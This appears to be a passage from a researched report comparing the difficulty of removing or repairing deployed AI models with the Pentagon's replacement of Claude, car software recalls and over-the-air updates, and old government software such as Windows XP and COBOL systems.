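The Pentagon could remove Claude in 2026, although Saunders's estimate might have suggested otherwise. His estimate may still have been right, because he was describing the replacement of a whole system, and much of the Pentagon's work may have involved only putting a new model into an existing one. The department also had unusually strong reasons to hurry.

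### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael's figure of 90% is hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10% could have included the most important work.

He also said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But former Defense Department officials and contractors, most of them speaking anonymously, told the BBC that Claude remained in use until late September, including inside Maven. They said it was used for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran.

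Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir may have switched Maven's main functions to another model early while some units kept running older tasks on Claude. Or Michael may have counted a system as moved once it had a substitute available, even if people were still using Claude. He had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to describe the move as quick and easy. The BBC's sources regarded Claude as a fundamental tool and may have noticed mainly where it was still in use. No independent source has settled the question, which matters because Maven was probably the hardest system to change. If Maven moved within a few months, deep integration was a smaller obstacle than many people expected, but if it was still using Claude in late September, it may have caused the delay.

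It is equally unclear how much the change hurt the department's work. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok faster than both. A contractor told Reuters Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to restrictions on those systems, such as the lack of API access and agents, which would slow down work with any model. The department has not published measurements of its work before and after the change.

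### Why it took seven months

Replacing the model itself was easy, and most of the time went on everything around it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that removing one model and installing another takes minutes, and cites a source close to Palantir who said it was simple.

Habit was one obstacle, because people who have used a model for months know which questions it handles badly and which answers to check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people come to trust machines too much, worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. This problem shrinks as people gain experience, and it doesn't prevent removal. Emotional attachment is harder to replace, as GPT-4o's users found, but there is little evidence of it among military staff, who complained about lost work.

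Custom prompts and agents take more effort to move to a new model. Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and had to rebuild parts of the software. Pentagon developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Someone also has to test each prompt again with the new model. To allow for this, OpenAI gives organisations whose work relies on an older model a limited period in which to keep using some older models, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

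Security approval depends on the institution's own rules. Anything that replaces Claude on a classified network has to pass strict reviews. Kahn said that at the Pentagon even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. The department can speed up a review if its leaders make it a priority, though a faster review may miss problems.

All of this took longer because no other model was approved to do Claude's classified work when the dispute began. The department had to approve a substitute before it could move any of the work. Michael later said that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of who made it.

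Suppose, using invented figures, that an institution needs five months to approve a new model, then three to rebuild its prompts and agents, then one to retrain its staff. If it has approved only one model, leaving that model takes nine months. If it has already approved a second, leaving takes four months, and if it has also kept its prompts and agents working on the second model, leaving takes one. The institution still does most of the same work, but does it before the emergency, and has to pay to keep the second model ready every year, including years when it doesn't need to switch.

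### What would have made Claude harder to remove

The Pentagon case is strong evidence that an institution can remove a deeply embedded model. The department removed Claude while using it in a war, and against the wishes of many of its own staff. However, the removal came late, and nobody has measured the disruption it caused.

Removal was easier in this case than it might be elsewhere because several other companies offered models of roughly similar ability and wanted the contract. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. An institution would be in a much worse position if only one model could do the job, or if the fault affected every available model. Some institutions still run decades-old software because they have no workable replacement.

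The Pentagon also chose to stop using Claude while Anthropic was still willing to supply it. The Pentagon could therefore set its own timetable, miss its deadline and keep using Claude where it had no replacement ready. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude because of a dangerous fault, staff would have found it much harder to delay, because they could not have kept sending requests to a model that Anthropic had shut down. However, Anthropic might have needed the cooperation of Palantir or the Pentagon to switch off a copy running inside a classified network.

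A provider that shuts down a hosted model can therefore act faster than the Pentagon did, but it leaves its customers to deal with the consequences. Someone using ChatGPT to plan a story can try another model the same evening, while a military unit that loses its targeting software during an operation may not have time to. The provider might hesitate to shut down a model for that reason, but neither case shows whether it would, because OpenAI chose its own date for retiring GPT-4o and Anthropic never wanted to withdraw Claude.

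## Over-the-air updates and recalls in cars

A modern car's software runs on computers inside the car, so the owner has a copy, as with a downloaded AI model. But the manufacturer can often replace that copy over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection, in what is called an over-the-air update, much as a provider can change a hosted model. Faulty updates are better documented than most faults in AI models because the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes manufacturers' reports on safety defects.

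### How a car installs an update

Most manufacturers' update systems follow roughly the same steps. The manufacturer puts the new software in a package and signs it. To do this, a program calculates the package's hash and uses the manufacturer's secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The car checks the signature with a matching public key, usually supplied in a certificate. If anyone has changed even one byte of the package, the hash no longer matches and the car should refuse the update.

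The car downloads the package in the background. The owner gets a message on the car's screen or a phone and picks a time to install it, since most cars cannot be driven during installation. Many car computers have two storage areas. The current software runs from one while the installer writes the new version to the other, and the car restarts from the second area. If the new version starts and passes its self-checks, the car keeps it. Otherwise the car restarts with the old version from the first area. Smaller control units may have room for only one version, so another computer has to keep a backup for them.

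This automatic return works well for failures the car can recognise within a minute or two, such as a damaged file, a loss of power or a program that crashes as it starts. It misses software that starts normally and malfunctions later. A self-check can confirm that the brake controller is running, but probably not that the brakes will still work at the bottom of a long hill. The signature doesn't catch these faults either, because it only proves who issued the software, and a manufacturer can sign a faulty version.

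Reversing a faulty car update a week later is harder than rolling back a hosted model. The manufacturer has to send the old version to every car as another update, and other computers in the car may by then depend on the new one. If the faulty update was a safety repair, reversing it also restores the original defect.

### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation 156 sets rules for vehicle software updates and came into force in January 2021. The European Union has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in if it suspects a defect.

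Under the regulation, an authority audits the manufacturer's procedures for updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify the vehicles an update is meant for, confirm that it will work with their other software and hardware, and keep records of what it changed. Before release, the manufacturer must also assess whether the update affects safe operation or anything the authority approved, such as the brakes. If it affects an approved system, the manufacturer may need a new approval. An identification number links each approved system to its software, so an inspector can check what a car is running. Abraham and Bucknall found that AI providers offer outsiders little of this sort.

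The car must also be able to reject inauthentic or altered updates and have enough power to finish installing an update. After a failed or interrupted update, it must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the user what the update is for, how long it should take and which functions will be unavailable. If driving during the installation would be unsafe, the manufacturer must prevent it.

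Most of these rules concern installation and record-keeping. The main protection against faulty software that installs correctly is the assessment before release, which depends on the manufacturer's engineers anticipating the fault.

### Why US law calls a software repair a recall

In US law, a recall is a set of duties that follow once a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the manufacturer must report the defect to NHTSA, tell the owners and provide a free remedy. NHTSA also tracks how many vehicles get the remedy. These duties apply whether a mechanic fits a new part or a server sends new software. Tesla carried out the first widely recognised over-the-air recall in 2014, for voltage fluctuations that could cause fires, according to Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026).

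A recall can come after the repair. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, finished correcting a fault in its cars on 17 November 2025 and decided on 2 December to recall them, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which NHTSA published. The recall put the defect, the number of cars and the promised remedy on the public record. NHTSA could then check whether the remedy had worked, as it did in Waymo's case.

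NHTSA (2025) treats any recall with an over-the-air remedy as high risk when it monitors manufacturers' progress, as it does air-bag recalls and recalls of more than 150,000 light vehicles.

### How many cars get the repair

Many recalled cars never get repaired. In 2021, NHTSA reported a repair rate of 69% for recalled passenger vehicles, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Of the 27.6 million vehicles recalled in 2021, 64.4% had been repaired by March 2025, according to Recall Masters, which used NHTSA's data and sells recall services to the car industry.

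Over-the-air recalls can do much better. The table compares Tesla's Autopilot recall (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026) with a Tesla air-bag recall (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743*, 2026) and a Chrysler brake recall (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V896*, 2025). The percentages are calculated from the numbers of vehicles.

| Recall | Repair | Vehicles | Share completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
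| Tesla: Autopilot controls | Over the air | 2,031,220 | 89.7% after one quarterly report, 94.4% after two, 98.8% after eight |
| Tesla: wrong driver's air bag | Workshop | 194 | 75.8% after eight |
| Chrysler: failing anti-lock brake module | Workshop | 317,630 | 11.3% after one, 12.0% after two |

The two Tesla recalls are the fairer comparison because they involve the same company over the same two years. But Tesla had only 194 owners to contact in the air-bag recall, so it might have been expected to reach nearly all of them. Chrysler's low figure may have causes other than the need to visit a workshop, such as a shortage of parts or cars with several previous owners. NHTSA's "remedied" totals also include cars that passed an inspection without needing a repair.

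Some software repairs still require a dealer to install them, including one for a fault that could cut drive power in hybrid Jeep Grand Cherokees. Envorso's *Loss of Drive Power* lists 91,787 vehicles in that recall and a completion rate of about 58%. That rate may cover only a few months, since owners got their letters in October 2025, but it suggests that the delivery method matters as well as the type of repair.

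The share of all recalls that manufacturers repaired by software in 2025 and 2026 is harder to determine. Envorso counts a recall as over-the-air only if NHTSA's description of the remedy uses that phrase or the abbreviation OTA. This can miss cases such as a 2025 Volvo brake recall, where the company's report described the remedy only as a "software upgrade", although owners could download it. The count also excludes software that dealers install. The share also depends on whether one counts recalls or vehicles, since Tesla's recall of 194 air bags and its recall of two million cars over Autopilot each count as one recall. Recall Masters reports unusually high first-year completion for recalls announced in 2025. More over-the-air repairs could partly explain that, but the figure alone doesn't show it.

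### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a set speed or following distance, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. NHTSA spent more than two years investigating crashes in which drivers had apparently stopped paying enough attention. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part, and concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes too weak for a system that needs constant supervision (NHTSA).

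NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of every car with any version of Autopilot, about two million. Its report said the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The update made the warnings larger on some models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It also changed the penalty for ignoring them. Drivers whose inattention made Autopilot switch off three times would generally lose it for a week, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

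By the end of March 2024, about nine in ten of the cars had the update. On 25 April NHTSA opened a "recall query" to examine whether the remedy was good enough. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites crashes in updated cars and the agency's own early tests of such cars as the main grounds for concern. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily turn it off, so a car could count as repaired without that part in use.

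The crashes alone do not prove that the update failed. Two million cars will have some crashes in four months whatever their software, and comparing crash rates would require the distance driven on Autopilot before and after the update. The tests are more direct evidence. According to PropertyCasualty360, NHTSA could not find a difference in when driver warnings began with the updated and older software. If the old warnings came too late, larger ones at the same moment might not help much.

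NHTSA asked Tesla how it had developed the remedy and how it had used human behaviour to test it, according to Fortune (2024). The question mattered because the defect lay partly in what drivers did. Tesla could confirm through its servers that a car had installed the new warnings, but not that the driver was looking at the road. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Tesla had tried to get away with "the least possible remedy".

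Tesla had also sent out updates that seemed to address NHTSA's concerns but were not part of the recall. One was meant to prevent crashes on slippery roads, and PropertyCasualty360 reports that NHTSA was looking into six such crashes after that update. NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had not treated these changes as safety repairs too. A manufacturer that quietly corrects a defect may help its drivers as much as a recall would, but it avoids reporting the defect and having the regulator check the result.

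NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query. Tesla continued to report installations, and by its latest count 23,728 cars still lacked the update. The doubt about whether the update works in the other two million cars is a much larger problem.

Other software repairs have satisfied the agency. In June 2026 it closed an inquiry into a loss of power steering in about 376,000 Teslas, after Tesla recalled them and sent a remote fix, according to Quartz (2026). It is easier to test whether power steering works than whether drivers are paying attention.

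### Faults caused by updates

In three cases, the update itself caused the fault. Rivian is an American electric vehicle maker, and FCA US makes Jeeps. The figures for Volvo and Jeep cover vehicles in the United States.

| | Rivian, 2023 | Volvo, 2025 | Jeep Wrangler 4xe, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | 1,463 | 11,469 | 24,238 |
| What failed | Screens and defroster controls | Brakes, after a long descent | Drive power, while moving |
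| Time to stop the rollout | About 2 hours | Not published | Not published |
| Repair | New update over the air | New update over the air | Change on FCA's servers; final repair unfinished in May 2026 |

Rivian released its update on 13 November 2023. Wassym Bensaid, Rivian's head of software, told Electrek that the company had tested the correct version for over a month on at least 1,000 vehicles. At the last step, someone selected the wrong link and sent out a build with the wrong security certificate. Rivian had tried this build on at least two development vehicles, but the wrong certificate did not affect them as it did customers' cars, so the final check missed the fault.

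Rivian's update, which had the wrong certificate, stalled partway through installation and left most of the infotainment system unusable. Ideally, a wrong certificate should stop an installation before it changes anything, and it isn't clear why the cars didn't return to the old version by themselves. The safety problem was that drivers might be unable to use the defroster, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2024).

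Rivian's staff first had to find out whether the cars were completely dead, because some owners said they were and others still had working displays. Dead cars would have needed a mechanic. But the phone app and the cars' critical systems still worked, so engineers used them to send a replacement for the damaged software. They released it on 15 November, and all 1,463 vehicles had it by 19 November. Rivian knew of no crashes or injuries.

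Owners also limited the damage by not installing the update right away. Bensaid said the update had affected about 3% of customers' vehicles, which implies a fleet of roughly 49,000.

Volvo's brake fault was much more dangerous and took far longer to find. According to NHTSA, it was in an update that Volvo had sent owners to fix rear-view cameras that could fail while the car was reversing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) traces the fault to version 3.5.14 of the brake software, released on 25 April 2025. In a driving mode that slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator, a car that coasted downhill for about a minute and a half could lose its brakes completely and without warning.

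A revised version of that report, also published by NHTSA, gives the timeline. Volvo received the first complaint on 13 May but could not reproduce the fault until 11 June, 47 days after the release. It sent owners a safety notice the next day and launched the recall on 16 June. It had reports of three accidents, none with injuries. The fault occurred only in a particular mode, on a long hill, when the driver stayed off the brake, so an ordinary test drive could easily miss it, and a self-check when the car started almost certainly would.

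About 1,000 owners still had the faulty software on 15 July, a month after the recall began. They had been warned and could protect themselves by switching off the driving mode. But it is a serious problem that 9% of the cars could still lose their brakes on a long hill, and Volvo could not fix them from its own servers the way OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o.

Volvo's slow diagnosis greatly increased its drivers' exposure to the fault. Rivian's faulty update was on 1,463 vehicles for at most six days, or fewer than 9,000 vehicle-days. Volvo's was on 11,469 cars for up to 52 days before the recall, or nearly 600,000 vehicle-days. The true figures are lower because owners installed the updates at different times, and the Volvo fault was dangerous only on certain hills.

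In the Jeep case, an update disrupted communication between the module that connects the car to the network and the processor that controls its hybrid engine. The processor could then reset while the car was being driven, cutting power without warning. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), FCA began receiving complaints on 10 October 2025 and opened an investigation on 14 October. NHTSA called the same day to say it had more than 200 complaints of its own. FCA then had 235 records that might relate to the fault, or about 1% of the vehicles if each record concerned a different one. It knew of no accidents or injuries.

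FCA prevented further losses of power by changing a setting on its servers. Jeep owners didn't have to install new software, so the repair was much like one to a hosted model. The change was only temporary, though, and *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), a copy of NHTSA's recall entry, still listed the final remedy as under development in May 2026, seven months later.

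### Robotaxi fleets

Robotaxis resemble hosted AI models more than private cars do, because one company owns the whole fleet and decides when each car gets an update. In 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because they sometimes stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then drove on too soon.

Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Together, the feature and the change caused the software to treat a car as being in the school bus's way and needing to move. As with GPT-4o's update, the fault came from an interaction that would have been hard to detect by examining either part alone.

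Waymo widely deployed the release in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a repair, which no owner could postpone, in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations, though Waymo reported no collisions.

Even so, a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. According to The Robot Report, a school district in Austin had already told Waymo in 2025 that five incidents had happened after the company promised that updates would solve the problem. The later incidents could have a different cause, which the inquiry is meant to establish, but missed installations cannot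 explain them because Waymo's update had reached every affected car.

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. After six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised closures. On 18 May seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and it restricted freeway driving again. In June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and it gave them new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November it recalled 4,488 robotaxis after cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the company had no final repair and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

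Waymo could take this precaution before it understood the fault, much as an AI provider can switch off a feature that is causing problems. Passengers lost the faster routes but could still travel. An AI provider whose model gives bad medical advice may find it harder to disable the dangerous function without losing useful ones.

A whole fleet can also stop by accident. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at about the same time in Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step into heavy traffic. Unlike a chatbot outage, this failure left users stranded in the middle of the road. The cause was unknown at the time, so this may not have been a faulty update, but a shared cause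 is likely when many cars fail together.

### How far the comparison with hosted AI goes

Carmakers, like providers of hosted AI models, can deliver both repairs and faults through a single update channel. In both cases, finding the cause of a fault can take as long as delivering the repair. Volvo took 29 days from the first complaint to reproduce its brake fault, and about 91% of the cars had received the correction 29 days after the recall began.

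A private car runs its own copy of the software, so it can usually keep driving if its manufacturer's servers fail, whereas a hosted model stops. But bad software stays in the car until something replaces it. If an update damages the parts that receive updates, the manufacturer may have to send a mechanic, as Rivian feared it would have to. Rolling back a hosted model avoids this problem.

Car owners can delay an update, but ChatGPT and Gemini users have no simple equivalent. Being able to wait protected most of Rivian's customers from a bad update, but it also left about 1,000 Volvo owners with bad brakes. A manufacturer could let owners postpone ordinary updates but install urgent safety repairs automatically. It would need a reliable way to tell the two apart, and safety repairs can also be faulty, as the one that introduced Volvo's brake fault was.

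The other large difference is how much becomes public. An AI provider usually decides how much to publish about a fault, even if the law requires it to inform the authorities. A carmaker that finds a safety defect in the United States must file a public report, usually with the number of vehicles involved and a dated account of what the company knew. NHTSA also collects complaints from drivers. It could therefore call FCA about more than 200 reports of failing Jeeps on the day the company began to investigate, and could question Tesla's and Waymo's repairs after both companies had installed them. Someone who notices that a chatbot has become worse can complain to its provider or post about it online, but no comparable public office gathers such reports and can demand an explanation.

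## Old software that cannot be retired

Cars wear out, so an unrepaired fault disappears when the car is scrapped. Software can stay in use much longer. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists a US Department of Defense system that was 60 years old and a Treasury system that was 59. Such software gets harder to replace the longer it runs.

### How software becomes hard to replace

A pension office's main program might date from 1978. At first only the clerks used its results, but over the years the office connected other programs to it, which pay the banks, inform the tax authority and print letters. Their developers fitted them to what the pension program actually does, including its oddities. If it drops half-pennies or always finishes by two in the morning, some other program will come to rely on that. A replacement that works better but differently can then break programs that the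 replacement's developers have never heard of.

Pension law also changes often, and programmers write each change into the code. The code now contains a special rule for widows of people who worked abroad before 1983, and nobody has a written copy of that rule. The code shows what the office does but not why, and the people who could have explained it have retired. A team writing a replacement has to decide whether each strange line is a legal requirement, a workaround for a machine scrapped in 1991, or a mistake.

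A manufacturer may test and certify a hospital scanner together with its operating system, so the hospital can't simply install a newer system. Few hospitals will throw away a scanner just because its software is old if it still takes good pictures. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found MRI scanners with Windows XP built in (*Investigation*, 2017). Hospitals could not update these scanners themselves, and the companies that managed the machines often gave poor support.

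Cost can also keep old software in use. Suppose the pension program costs £2 million a year to run, rising by 10% a year as programmers who understand it become scarce. A replacement costs £12 million, all in the first year, plus £1 million a year to run. A manager who compares only the coming year's costs will keep the old program for 20 years, because its yearly cost does not pass the replacement's first-year cost of £13 million until the 21st. By then the office will have spent about £115 million, compared with £32 million if it had replaced the program at the start.

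The manager also has better reasons to wait, since the replacement might fail and the savings would mostly go to a successor's budget. "We've been kicking this can down the road," said Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on government IT, in the podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025).

### Windows XP and WannaCry

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 and ended general support in April 2014. XP was then still one of the most widely used versions of Windows, and some governments paid for extra support. The UK government bought another year of fixes for public bodies. It also told NHS trusts, which run England's hospitals and some other health services, that they needed "robust plans" to leave XP by April 2015. Two years after that deadline, about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still used XP.

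On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding payment to unlock them. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows file sharing and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 NHS trusts, 34 of which had infected machines. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. A security researcher found a way to switch it off that evening, which prevented worse disruption.

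Microsoft responded with a free repair for XP, a step it called "highly unusual" in *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017). Until then, only customers paying for custom support could get one. Microsoft had released a repair for supported versions of Windows in March, and NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT, had alerted trusts to it eight weeks before the attack. The National Audit Office reports that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which was still supported, and that nobody had installed the repair on them. Many news stories had blamed the attack on XP instead.

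More than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7, so it would have accounted for most infections even if XP machines had been equally at risk. Data from beyond the NHS are stronger evidence that WannaCry mainly hit Windows 7. The security company Kaspersky found that 98.4% of the attacks it saw were on Windows 7, according to Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry*. That figure counts attacks that Kaspersky's software detected and blocked on its customers' computers, not computers that WannaCry locked. Another firm, BitSight, put Windows 7's share of infections at 67%, as Ars Technica reported.

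In the WannaCry attack, failure to install an available repair mattered more than the end of support. But XP's owners were partly lucky, because WannaCry's attack code did not work reliably on XP, according to Computerworld. A better-written program could have infected those machines too, and most of their owners would have had no repair to install.

NHS Digital could send alerts but could not order trusts to act on them, and before the attack the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. By Sunday evening, two days after the attack began, 44% of GP practices had the necessary repairs.

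### The end of support for Windows 10

Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10 on 14 October 2025 but kept offering security fixes to people who signed up for them. Households can get the fixes free if they sync their settings with a Microsoft account, or pay $30 once for up to ten computers, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*. The offer was supposed to end in October 2026, but in June of that year Microsoft extended it to 12 October 2027 by editing a support page. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* notes that the company made no announcement.

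Businesses pay more, at $122 per computer for the second year, or $183 if they skipped the first year and have to pay for it too, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 10 ESU Year 2* (2026). The price doubles each year, so three years come to about $427. This makes each further year of delay harder to justify. But a memory shortage has also made computers about 18% more expensive in 2026, according to *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026). The Dutch article estimates that a company with 25 Windows 10 computers would pay over €14,000 extra if it put off replacing them for two years.

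It is hard to say how many people have left Windows 10. Statcounter, which records visits to a sample of websites, gave it 42.7% of Windows desktops in November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling*. By February 2026 its share was 26.45%, after a fall of nine percentage points in one month, according to Neowin's *Statcounter reports massive Windows 11 market share increase* (2026). That many people probably did not replace their computers or operating systems in four weeks, so part of the drop may come from how Statcounter collects its data. The Dutch article still gives Windows 10 almost 28% of the world's desktop web traffic in November 2026. It also cites a count by the software company Lansweeper that found Windows 10 on one in six business machines running Windows.

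Those business machines averaged 1,903 known, unrepaired flaws each, compared with 652 for machines running Windows 11. The version of Windows may not account for the whole difference, because owners who put off one update probably put off others. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) also reports that the move to Windows 11 is slowing. The remaining machines may be the hardest to replace, or their owners may see no reason to hurry while the fixes continue.

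### COBOL and where it still runs

COBOL, short for Common Business-Oriented Language, is a programming language from 1959. Its instructions read like stiff English, such as `SUBTRACT TAX FROM GROSS GIVING NET`. It handles money as exact decimal amounts and reliably processes long files of records, which is most of what a payroll or benefits office needs.

Unlike XP, COBOL still has suppliers who sell the tools and large computers that run it. Both Treasury systems on GAO's list use COBOL, and GAO rates their hardware and software as supported. But there is a shortage of people who know the language, and especially of people who know a particular program.

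All 50 US states once used COBOL to pay unemployment benefits, and 28 still did in 2020, according to *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026). Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, relied mainly on emails to state officials, news articles and a national support centre's list of modernised systems. This count is more useful than the widely quoted estimates of hundreds of billions of lines of COBOL worldwide, which outsiders can't easily check.

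### What old benefit systems cost in 2020

Before the pandemic, states that used COBOL systems for unemployment claims had a smaller share of very late payments than other states. In March 2020 claims reached record levels, and Congress then changed the rules. Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been extending for 50 years. It rejected more than 250,000 claims that year, up from 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and staff had to handle each one by hand. The unit that did this work grew from 16 people to 140. In June the state was still working through claims from March.

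The old systems also affected the law. Congress wanted to raise benefits to a larger share of each person's former pay, but an adviser to the House Speaker told Navarrete that reprogramming the state systems to do this would have taken too long. Congress gave everyone an extra $600 a week instead, and the typical recipient received more than their old job had paid.

To estimate the wider cost, Navarrete compared credit and debit card spending in the two groups of states before and after 13 March 2020, when the federal government declared an emergency:

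Effect = (change in COBOL states) − (change in other states)

This removes fixed differences between states, such as their usual level of spending, and anything that affected the whole country equally. In the simple comparison, spending fell 4.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere. But COBOL states leaned more Democratic and their residents were more cautious about the virus, so they might have spent less anyway. Controlling for each state's Republican vote in 2016 reduced the gap to 2.8 points. Adding other controls, such as Covid cases, poverty and unemployment, left it between 2.4 and 2.8.

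Two other results fit the idea that late benefits were to blame. The share of first payments that took more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states. Spending by the richest quarter of people, who were the least likely to need unemployment benefits, showed no clear effect. Spending by the poorest quarter also showed no clear effect, which fits less well, though that estimate was less precise.

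The 2.8-point estimate still looks large. Navarrete cites research finding that the extra $600 a week raised total US spending by 2.7%. If both figures are right, old software reduced spending in the COBOL states by roughly as much as the whole supplement raised it, although only about two more payments in every hundred were very late. Two things could help explain this: the delay figures leave out people who could not file a claim or gave up trying, and each lost purchase also reduces somebody else's income. But the political control may have missed some differences in how people responded to the virus. Navarrete also acknowledges that COBOL stands in for other signs of an old system, such as a website that doesn't work on phones.

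Navarrete converts the estimate into about $40 billion of lost output in the COBOL states between April and July 2020. Replacing their systems would have cost less than $500 million in total if every state had paid what Wisconsin later agreed to pay a contractor, $16.5 million over four years. Software projects often go over budget, but replacement would have been worthwhile even if both figures were wrong by a factor of five. The states had little incentive to replace the systems because they would have paid for the work themselves, while most of the loss fell on unemployed people and the businesses where they would have spent the money.

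Newer software did not eliminate long delays. In the second half of 2020, more than 15% of first payments took over 70 days, both in states with newer software and in states with older software.

### Slow progress in the US government

The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and related security, about 80% of it on systems it already has. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office named ten old systems that most needed replacing and put the cost of running them at about $337 million a year. FedScoop reported that by February 2025 agencies had finished replacing three of the ten, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense.

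In 2025, GAO drew up a new list of 11 systems that were 23 to 60 years old. Four were also on the 2019 list.

| Condition of the 11 systems | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Use an outdated programming language | 8 |
| Run with known security weaknesses | 7 |
| Have hardware or software without support | 4 |
| Have a complete replacement plan | 3 |
| Have no replacement plan | 2 |

GAO had asked the White House budget office for almost a decade to make agencies identify such systems, without success, so it asked Congress to require replacement plans. A bill introduced in April 2026 would make agencies list every old system and plan what to do with it, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise*.

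Funding helps agencies replace old software, but the savings come slowly. By June 2025 a federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 modernisation projects, and 11 of them had saved a total of $13.5 million, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Forecasts for 24 projects add up to $1.06 billion in future savings, but these may be optimistic, because officials on some projects that fell short said that moving to the new system had cost more than they expected (Nextgov's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026)). The agency that runs the fund objects that GAO's savings total leaves out spending that agencies avoided.

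### Converting old code with AI

AI could make replacement much cheaper, because a language model can read millions of lines of unfamiliar code and describe what they do. Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that its in-house AI tool had gone through nine million lines of old code in about five months, turning it into plain-English descriptions that programmers use to write a new version. The bank estimated that the tool had saved its programmers 280,000 hours, but that figure doesn't show how many old systems the bank has switched off.

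Checking a converted program may take longer than writing it. The pension office could run both versions on the same past cases and investigate every difference. But even a large random sample could miss the rule about widows if it affects only one case in 100,000. An AI model can help by finding the rule in the code and writing a test for it, but someone who knows pension law still has to say whether the rule is right. The office also needs staff who understand the new code, or it will have the same problem again.

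Better tools give managers another reason to wait. If conversion will cost half as much in two years, putting it off looks sensible, and the same argument may still apply then.

### What hosted models have in common with old software

A hospital could keep using Windows XP after 2014, and Wisconsin could keep using COBOL for as long as it could find programmers. The risk grew, but neither system stopped working on a particular day. Users of a hosted model have no copy of it, so they lose access on the date its provider chooses. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it, much as the hospital could keep running XP.

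Organisations can still become dependent on a hosted model in many of the same ways, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The bank that uses a hosted model to read loan applications has other software that relies on exactly how the model answers, much as other programs rely on the pension office's old software. Bank staff will also add lines to the prompts after incidents that are later forgotten.

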